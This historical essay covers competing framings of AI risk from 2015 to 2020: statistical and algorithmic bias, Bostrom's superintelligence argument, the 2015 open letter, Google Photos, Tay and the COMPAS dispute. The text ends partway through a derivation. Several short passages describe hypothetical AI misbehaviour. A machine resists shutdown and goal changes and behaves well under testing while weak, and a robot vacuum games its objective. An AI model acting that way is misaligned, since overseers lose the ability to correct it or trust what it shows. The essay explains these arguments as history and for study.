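# How the word "bias" was used in debates about AI risk, 2015 to 2020

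## What "bias" meant, and what the two kinds of warning were about

Between 2015 and 2020, newspapers, companies and researchers argued about which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) were most worrying. Some writers warned that future machines could escape human control or even end humanity. Others replied that the real danger was "bias", meaning that computer systems treated some groups of people worse than others.

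In the *bias framing*, the main danger of AI is that systems already in use treat groups of people in unfair or prejudiced ways. In the *catastrophic-risk framing*, the main danger is loss of human control, mass harm or human extinction. A person can have both worries, and much of the argument was about which of them deserved more attention and money.

The word "bias" itself caused some of the confusion. By 2015 it had at least four technical uses, only one of which was about fairness.

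### Four uses of one word

For statisticians, bias is the gap between an estimate's average value and the true value. If θ is the true quantity and θ̂ is the estimate of it, then

Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average that the estimate would reach over endless repetitions of the same procedure. Bensinger, in *Biases*, the March 2015 introduction to a book of essays on human reasoning, illustrated the idea with an urn of 70 white balls and 30 red ones. Suppose that someone who cannot see inside draws ten balls, counts the reds and multiplies by ten. A fair handful holds exactly three reds only about 28 per cent of the time, so most guesses are wrong. But the average guess over many handfuls is 30, and the bias is 30 − 30 = 0. Now make the white balls heavier, so that they sink and half of the balls near the top are red. The average handful holds five reds, the average guess is 50,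 and the bias is 50 − 30 = +20. Drawing a thousand handfuls instead of one does not help, because their average settles ever more firmly on 50.

Bias in this sense involves no wrongdoing, and statisticians do not always treat it as a fault. They often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which equals its variance (the scatter of the guesses around their own average) plus the square of its bias. Guesses from the fair urn have a bias of 0 and a variance of about 191, so their mean squared error is also about 191. Someone with a hunch that the urn holds 40 red balls could instead report the midpoint between 40 and the guess from the handful. That cuts the variance to a quarter, about 48, and introduces a bias of 5, for a mean squared error of about 48 + 25 = 73. The biased guess is much better by this measure, although a hunch of 54 or more would cancel the gain.

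In machine learning, where programs derive rules from examples, *inductive bias* means the assumptions that let a program generalise from those examples to new cases. For instance, a program that fits a straight line through past house prices assumes that price rises evenly with size. Without some such assumption it could not predict the price of the next house, which is why Bensinger called this bias valuable and necessary.

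The moral sense of "bias" entered computing well before 2015. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reserved the word for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. They did not call a program biased for refusing credit to people with consistently poor payment records, because that is a reasonable ground for refusal. Under their definition, a random glitch that treats one customer unfairly is not bias either, because it follows no pattern.

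They sorted such bias into three types by origin. *Pre-existing* bias comes from social institutions and attitudes, as when a lending program copies a bank's old habit of avoiding certain neighbourhoods. *Technical* bias comes from the limits of the tools. In their well-known example of airline reservation systems, a travel agent's screen had room for only a few flights at a time, so the rule that ordered the list could steer bookings towards some airlines. *Emergent* bias appears only in use, when the users or the society around a system change. A program that assigned new doctors to hospitals was designed when few married couples applied together, and it served couples badly once many did. Cleaning up the data would not have prevented this, since nothing was wrong with the data when the designers finished. Later writers mostly called all of this *algorithmic bias*, meaning systematic and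 unfair differences in how a computer system treats groups of people.

On 1 July 2015 Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, how hiring software could discriminate without anyone intending it. An employer must first define "good employee" in measurable terms, and different definitions may favour different groups. The software then derives its rules from past decisions, so if managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges, it will tend to reject them too. The records may also lack the detail needed to judge people with unusual backgrounds, and some useful predictors are closely correlated with race or sex. American civil-rights law calls the result *disparate impact*, meaning that a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group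 more than others. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it, and the plaintiff can answer that a less discriminatory rule would serve as well.

Barocas and Selbst also warned of "sampling bias" in their testimony. This is the urn problem again, so a single document on job discrimination used "bias" in both the statistical and the legal sense. A year later, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), they concluded that efforts to eliminate prejudice would not be enough and that the law needed to re-examine what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

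Writers on human extinction used "bias" to mean a fault in human judgement. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the theory of smarter-than-human AI. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) drew on the experimental psychology of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their account, people judge by heuristics, shortcuts that usually give good answers quickly but also produce systematic errors, called cognitive biases.

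Yudkowsky wanted to know why people misjudge dangers to the whole species. One reason he gave was availability. People estimate how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers an extinction. He compared this with residents of flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst possible. Another reason was scope neglect. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold rise in the risk of death raised the amount people would pay only about fourfold. Yudkowsky added from his own experience that extinction seems to belong to a "separate magisterium", where people who would never hurt a child remark calmly that humanity may not deserve to survive. The step from birds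 and tap water to extinction is a plausible inference, but nobody had tested it directly.

Some of these errors can lead people to overrate catastrophe. People often find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although every added detail makes it less probable. In one experiment, professional forecasters gave higher odds to a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in US-Soviet relations than a separate group gave to the break alone. The same mistake should make a vivid story of robot revolt seem more likely than it is, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He said he had made such errors himself, and called his earlier estimate of a 90 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025 gibberish. He also cautioned that anyone who knows a list of biases can find one in every unwelcome argument, and that critics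 should refute an opponent's facts before attributing the opponent's views to bias, advice that few people on either side of the later quarrel took.

An employer might use a model to predict how long applicants would stay in a job, then hire those with the longest predicted stays. In 2015, three listeners might have understood the sentence "the model is biased" in different ways. A statistician would have taken it to mean that the predictions were, on average, too high or too low. If every prediction were two months too long, the model would be biased in that sense, but the ranking of applicants would be the same, and so would the hiring.

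To a civil-rights lawyer, a biased model is one that turns away more people of one race or sex. Barocas and Selbst told the commission about Evolv, a company that sold predictions of which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors, but dropped it because distance is also a rough guide to race where neighbourhoods are racially segregated. A model that kept it could be free of statistical bias and still reject Black applicants at a higher rate. Barocas and Selbst described such models as "too good" and thought that disparate-impact law would handle them poorly, because an accurate prediction of something relevant to the job is easy to defend.

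A writer on extinction risk who hears that a model is biased probably takes it as a remark about people. The "model" might be an expert's calculation that some disaster has odds of a million to one, and the bias would be the expert's overconfidence. If told the remark was about hiring software, the writer might well agree that the employer should fix it, but still see no bearing on whether a far more capable machine would obey its makers. Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, saw that the word could cause confusion. He noted that people usually call someone biased to accuse them of being unfair, and that cognitive bias is "a different beast altogether".

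### Machines beyond control

The best-known statement of the catastrophic-risk framing is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every field. The case for danger starts from the possibility that machines able to do AI research would help build better machines, which would do the research faster still. AI might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in years, or in days.

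Bostrom next argued that a machine of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, even a trivial one such as making as many paper clips as possible. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that a machine with nearly any goal would have reason to stay switched on, to keep people from changing its goal and to acquire more resources. The paper-clip machine could therefore kill people without hating them, because they might switch it off and because they take up land and materials it could use.

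Testing offers limited reassurance, because a machine whose goals conflicted with its makers' would have reason to behave well while it was still weak. Bostrom concluded that researchers had to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one. Critics could dispute any step in this argument, particularly the speed of the transition, and in 2014 nobody had a machine to test it on. The argument's strength lay in its reasoning and the size of the stakes, while people warning about biased software could point to particular employers and applicants.

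That difference in starting point also shaped two research communities. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the field called AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's work on existential risk, and the field called AI ethics to older studies of how technology affects society, which gained momentum once systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. Both fields took definite shape from the mid-2010s.

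Both worries involve turning a loose goal into an exact target. Barocas and Selbst began with an employer who must translate "good employee" into a number. Bostrom's paper-clip maker gives a machine a target, and the machine pursues it and ignores everything the maker forgot to mention. People convinced by one story had some reason to take the other seriously, though getting from a skewed shortlist of job applicants to human extinction requires all of Bostrom's further assumptions about ability and speed.

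### Frames, legibility and crowding out

To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them prominent, so as to suggest a particular problem, cause and remedy. This definition follows *Framing* (Entman 1993), which says that frames typically define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a treatment. Entman's example was American foreign news during the Cold War, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. The two framings of AI danger differ on the same four points.

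| | Bias framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Systems in use treat some groups worse than others | People lose control of AI, with mass harm or extinction |
| Cause | Past prejudice in the records, unrepresentative data, careless choice of what to predict | Very capable machines whose goals conflict with human interests |
| Moral judgement | An injustice for which an employer, public body or developer should answer | Recklessness towards everyone alive and everyone who might follow |
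| Remedy | Audits, better data, anti-discrimination law | Research on control, done before the machines arrive |

Entman stressed that a frame also directs attention away from what it leaves out. He cited an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22 per cent chose it.

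Omission can also reinforce itself. Entman argued that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders debated whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. Because negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not part of that debate, reporters gave it little space, few people supported it, and officials felt no pressure to consider it. Citing the sociologist William Gamson, he added that once a frame becomes a standard term, such as "affirmative action", speakers who use other words risk losing credibility or confusing their listeners. If "bias" became the standard term for what was wrong with AI, people with a different complaint had to restate it as a kind of bias or risk going unheard.

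Some concerns are also more *legible* than others, meaning that people can describe them in terms an institution can recognise, measure and act on. Unequal hiring was highly legible in the United States by 2015. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female ones, the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign, and an agency exists to act on it. Fairness metrics, formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups, later extended this kind of counting to software. Extinction has no past cases to count and no injured party to file a complaint. Yudkowsky quoted the essayist Nassim Taleb's remark that prevention is "not easily perceived, measured, or rewarded". Legibility is a poor guide to importance, however, since a harm that is easy to count may be small, and a danger may be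 hard to measure because it is not real.

Many people in the debate believed that one concern was *crowding out* the other, meaning that it gained attention or resources at the other's expense. The most common version was the *distraction argument*, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms happening now. The reverse is equally possible. An institution might address bias because it can measure bias, and leave catastrophe aside.

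A falling share is poor evidence for either claim. If a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI one year, 20 of them about catastrophe, and 400 the next year, 40 of them about catastrophe, the share halves while the number of articles about catastrophe doubles. A fall in the number would be better evidence, but it could also have another cause, such as fading interest in a book from 2014. A concern may also grow more slowly than it would have alone, and detecting that requires a comparison with cases where the rival concern was absent.

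News coverage is a good place to look for one warning crowding out the other, because editors have limited space and few reporters who know the subject. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) applied Entman's definition of framing to five US papers from 2009 to 2018 and coded "embedded bias" and the "run-away-train" as separate risks. One article could receive several codes, so a story that mentioned both risks could be coded for both. If crowding out occurred, catastrophe stories would fall soon after bias stories increased, or the other way round, in the same papers and with total coverage of AI roughly flat. Evidence that reporters moved from one subject to the other would strengthen the case.

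Many companies published AI principles, which were lists of promises about how they would build and use AI. A company could add fairness to its list without removing anything. Persuasive evidence that concern about bias displaced concern about catastrophe would be a revised list that dropped a promise about catastrophe as it added one about bias. A budget or group of staff that moved from one problem to the other would be better evidence. A list that never mentioned catastrophe is weak evidence, since the company may never have thought of including it.

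The main research venue for work on bias was the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which grew out of the FAT/ML workshops and was first called FAT*. Its growth alone cannot show that safety research lost anything, because its organisers set it up for a different subject. Any such loss would show up in general machine-learning conferences, where both kinds of paper compete for acceptance, and in the careers and grants of people who could have worked on either problem.

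To test whether worry about catastrophe crowds out worry about bias in individual people, researchers can randomly assign participants to read about catastrophe, bias or something unrelated, and then ask how much each danger worries them. If it does, those who read about catastrophe should worry less about bias than those who read the unrelated text. Such tests are better than inferring the answer from newspapers because, as Entman pointed out, a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers. One explanation of the bird study is that people set aside a certain sum for "the environment" and offer that sum whatever the question. If so, a fixed budget of concern seems likely. An ordinary survey in which the people most worried about extinction were also the most worried about bias would be only weak evidence against a fixed budget, because some people worry more than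 others about everything.

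## 2015 to spring 2016: warnings of extinction and the first scandals over biased software

At the start of 2015, warnings that AI could cause human extinction had little to do with warnings about biased software. People who feared extinction were writing in newspapers and raising money. Lawyers and a small number of computer scientists were working on discrimination by software, and had held their first FAT/ML workshop only in December 2014.

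### The open letter and its headlines

A Johnny Depp film had helped the extinction warning reach a wide public the year before. *The Independent* printed *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) on 1 May, while the film was in cinemas. In it, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever. They said that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might later bring both great wealth and great upheaval to the economy. Further ahead, a machine that kept improving its own design might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not even understand. They wrote that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls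 it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

They complained that hardly anyone was preparing. They argued that people would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, yet little serious research on AI's risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. The article does not mention software that treats some groups worse than others, although the question of who controls AI could easily have led to that subject.

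Tegmark was president of one of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute. On 2 January 2015 it gathered about 70 researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference without reporters, and on 11 January it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explained that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not call for a pause or for regulation, and it did not mention extinction; its strongest warning was about "potential pitfalls".

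More than 8,000 people eventually signed. They included Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but also Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who were both sceptical that machines would take over. The text was mild enough for people with such different views to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer feared extinction.

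The detail was in an attached document with the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell and Tegmark drafted with the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey. Much of it concerns the near future: unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy. It also sets out four engineering problems:

- *verification*: proving that a system meets its specification
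- *validity*: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway
- *security*: stopping unauthorised people from manipulating it
- *control*: letting people correct it once it is running

The paper illustrated validity with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

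They then applied the four headings to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They shared Bostrom's worry that such a machine would resist being switched off, and wanted research on "corrigible" systems, ones that would accept correction. They acknowledged that a panel of AI researchers had reported "overall skepticism" in 2009 about an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. But they compared the research to home insurance, which people buy for a modest premium even though their house will probably never burn down, and argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of very capable AI was negligible. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

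The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the body of the document. Its one reference to unequal harm, under the heading of jobs, is a suggestion that it could be useful to study inequality from automation, which may fall "disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". That passage is about who loses income when machines take over work, not how a program judges people. The institute's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, also omits discrimination from its law and ethics list.

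The agenda covered present-day harms, including those involving privacy, weapons and car crashes. Discrimination would have fit under its headings too, since a hiring program that met its specification but turned away women would clearly fail on validity. The people who wrote the agenda had probably not seen the small literature on discriminatory software. A revised version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), appeared in the last 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, after the Google Photos scandal. It still contained only the one sentence about race, class and gender, though it may have been accepted before the scandal, since journals often accept articles long before they print them. The revision did add a protest against people who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

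The open letter was mild, but some reporters made it sound frightening. Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), for the technology site CNET, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though one that was decades away. The headline of the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was wrong, because the signatories had asked for more research. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was calmer and listed weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control side by side.

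Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (January 2015) noted that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who did help, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm the alarm in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. The magazine's example of a nearer problem was a mortgage company whose software digs so deep into an applicant's data that it violates the applicant's privacy and perhaps the law. The example concerned privacy rather than racial discrimination, despite the long history of discrimination in American mortgage lending.

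The alarming headlines still had some basis, since the institute's stated purpose was to reduce risks to humanity's survival. That same week Musk gave it $10 million and spoke of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". *Popular Science* added a note to its article conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), most of Musk's money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported grants to 37 projects, including $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", and a further $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. In a plan published by the Future of Life Institute, one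 group of researchers proposed to build toy models of a corrigible agent, one without the usual incentive to resist when programmers try to fix errors in its goals. This work was abstract, almost mathematical, though The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

That December, *The Financial Times* reported on a $1 billion project by Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others to set up OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) surveyed British newspapers and found that Musk was mentioned more often from 2015 onwards, alongside Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees.

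### Sceptics who worried about jobs

Many AI researchers disliked this coverage. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, called the enslavement of humanity by machines "a trope of science fiction that will likely never arrive". Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher who had signed the open letter, worried in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) that extinction talk could put off investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed it might target scientists.

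Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the sceptic whose phrase lasted. In a February 2015 interview with the website Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might be dying of pollution there hundreds of years from now, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He used machine translation to argue that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Programs had by then been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people did.

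Ng's comparison combines a claim about timing with a claim that early work is useless. Russell and colleagues disputed both. They thought that even a small chance of success in the foreseeable future justified some research, and they tried to show with their list of problems that there was work to do. Ng also said that software was becoming more intelligent without becoming sentient, but that does not answer Bostrom, whose paper-clip machine needs neither consciousness nor malice. The two sides did disagree about timing, and in 2015 nobody had a good way to settle it.

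The more serious problem Ng named was unemployment. In Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, he mentioned the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States whose jobs self-driving vehicles might affect, and called the hype about "evil killer robots" an "unnecessary distraction" from that conversation. This is the distraction argument, with jobs as the neglected harm. Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng repeated the comparison with Mars at a conference on 9 March 2016 and again predicted that robots would take people's jobs. Google's scandal over Black faces had already happened by then, and Microsoft had a scandal of its own two weeks later.

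### Google Photos

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer from Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "Gorillas". The app, which Google had launched in May, automatically sorted pictures by what they showed. Such software learns from a large collection of labelled pictures and then gives new pictures the labels that seem to fit. Alciné complained on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had used.

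Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The first fix did not work. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) gives the fullest version of Zunger's explanation, which was that obscured faces can confuse image recognition and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He promised longer-term work on which words the app should be careful about using for photos of people, and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. The first is much easier, but blocking the label "gorilla" would prevent the app from repeating the insult and might not improve its recognition of Black people.

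Zunger also said that the app used to tag people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons. That suggests a general weakness in the software, but it does not show that the errors were equally common for everyone. "Gorilla" is also a worse insult than "dog" because it has a long history as a racist slur. Testing whether the app was biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense would have required counting its mistakes on many light-skinned and dark-skinned faces, and Google published no such count. A shortage of Black faces among the sample images is a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company could confirm it because Google did not describe those images.

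A Google spokeswoman told the BBC on Wednesday 1 July that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Barocas and Selbst gave their testimony on hiring software the same day. The two events concerned the same subject but, judging by the news reports, had no vocabulary in common. *The Guardian* put "racist" in its headline and never used the word "bias". CBS called the problem "mis-tagging", and Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) attributed it to a probable error in the facial recognition technology. In September, WNYC introduced *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) as a story about a "racist slur" and the machines behind it.

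*The Guardian* noted that Google was not alone. In May, the photo site Flickr had tagged pictures of Black people "ape" and "animal", and pictures of concentration camps "jungle gym". Flickr told users that its algorithm would learn from the mistake if they deleted a wrong tag, so it relied on the people it had insulted to correct the errors.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) explains that Tay used other people's responses to refine its own way of talking. Users could therefore help train it by sending it enough abuse, and some set out to do so. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted racist and political remarks and then began to produce its own. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

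Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology titled *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the team had built filters, run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot, and that an earlier Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China without similar trouble. He blamed a "coordinated attack" that had exploited a "vulnerability" in Tay. He said Microsoft took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

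Microsoft's apology for its chatbot Tay's tweets used the language of computer security, close to the security heading in the January 2015 research priorities, which was about preventing intentional manipulation. Lee called the tweets "offensive and hurtful", and the word "bias" does not appear in the apology. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) kept to the company's tone, but other headlines were blunter. The references in Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* include a *Guardian* headline about a "racist hijacking" and one from Ars Technica about a "neo-Nazi millennial chatbot".

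Whether Tay was biased depends on the definition. It insulted whole groups of people but did not decide who got a job or a loan. Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of emergent bias comes closest, because the trouble appeared only when people its designers had not expected began using the bot.

Google and Microsoft each described a fault that their own engineers would fix. Neither account gave a regulator or outside auditor a role, and most reporters who called the products racist did not ask for one. So by the spring of 2016, public anger about racist software was well established but not yet linked to the bias framing and its legal and statistical remedies.

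By October 2016 that had changed. Hawking told an audience in Cambridge that month that AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". The next day a writer in the New Statesman objected that this warning "homogenises humans", because what is best for some people may be worst for others. The writer revisited Google Photos and Tay, asked readers to imagine "racial bias" in job screening, mortgage advice and insurance, and quoted Calum Chace, an author of books on AI, who called bias in AI systems "a vital issue". The facts about the two products were the same as before, but the article listed them alongside newer cases, including American software that predicted who would commit crimes and rated Black people as higher risks.

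## 2016: the "Machine Bias" investigation and the mathematics of fairness

The best-known American program for predicting who would commit crimes was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A company called Northpointe sold it to courts, jails and probation departments. On 23 May 2016 Julia Angwin and three other journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation whose subtitle described the software as "biased against blacks". Google had never published a count of its photo app's mistakes on light-skinned and dark-skinned faces, but Angwin and her colleagues could count COMPAS's mistakes by race because they had public records from Florida.

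COMPAS uses 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. One asks whether a parent ever went to jail. Another asks whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". None asks about race. Risk scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe kept the calculation secret. In 2018 the company, by then renamed equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questions concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

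A COMPAS score could affect how long a defendant spent in prison. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

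Broward County, Florida, which includes Fort Lauderdale, used the scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial, not for sentencing. Its sheriff's office had adopted them in 2008 instead of building another jail. ProPublica opened its article with two arrests there. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had tried to ride off with a friend on a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

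### Counting errors in Broward County

Two cases prove little about a program that had scored thousands of people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records up to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

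The reporters counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count. The reporters then tried to remove everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people. They called every medium or high score "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervising agencies pay more attention to both. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

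| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45 per cent) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23 per cent). The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48 per cent of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

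The reporters also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They concluded that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for age, sex, criminal history and whether they reoffended.

The investigation provided much less evidence about how the scores affected defendants. In Broward County, defendants with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay bail. The judge who handled most of the release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The study measured unequal errors in risk labels, but nobody knows how much unequal jail time those errors caused.

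### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered with a 37-page paper. According to ProPublica's July 2016 reply, the company called the uneven errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Northpointe argued that a test that was right equally often for both races could not be biased, and that the errors the reporters had counted were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice.

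This has some merit. A judge who sees a score does not know whether the defendant will reoffend, so wants to know how often people with that score do. The Florida records supported Northpointe on this question. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016), published in the *Washington Post* that October, reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases and found that 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

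The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp thought that the reporters had misunderstood the word "bias". In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in September 2016, they pointed out that educational and psychological testing already had a standard definition. A test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. A gap between the groups' average scores does not make it biased. They applied this definition to 5,278 of the Broward defendants and found similar rates of reoffending at each risk level: 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of Black defendants at low risk, 53 and 56 per cent at medium, and 73 and 75 per cent at high.

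Flores and colleagues also objected that the reporters had tested the scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole, although Broward did use them before trial. They also objected that the reporters had grouped medium scores with high ones. Northpointe made the same complaint about the grouping, and ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered it by counting only high scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 16 per cent of Black ones and 5 per cent of white ones had high scores, so Black defendants were about three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with about twice when medium scores were included.

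The criminologists also worried about the political effect of a mistaken charge of racism. Risk scores generally predict better than unaided professional judgement, and reformers hoped to use them to send fewer people to prison, so such a charge might keep a worse system in place. One of the criminologists, Christopher Lowenkamp, worked for the administrative office of the US courts, which had developed its own risk score, but the argument is reasonable. ProPublica had not compared COMPAS's errors with those of judges.

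The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and biased from that of the defendant.

### How both sides could be right

The two sides had divided the same counts by different totals. Four quantities describe what happened in each group.

| Quantity | Meaning here | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | Share of all defendants who reoffend | 51% | 39% |
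| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of those rated higher risk who reoffend | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders whom the software rates higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders whom the software rates low risk | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe relied on the PPVs, which are close, while ProPublica relied on the two error rates, which are not. In October 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a paper showing that the four quantities are mathematically related. The revised version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017), states the relation but omits the short derivation.

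Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the software catches all of them except the share that it misses. The number of correct higher-risk ratings, or true positives, is therefore

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, but the software wrongly flags some of them:

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

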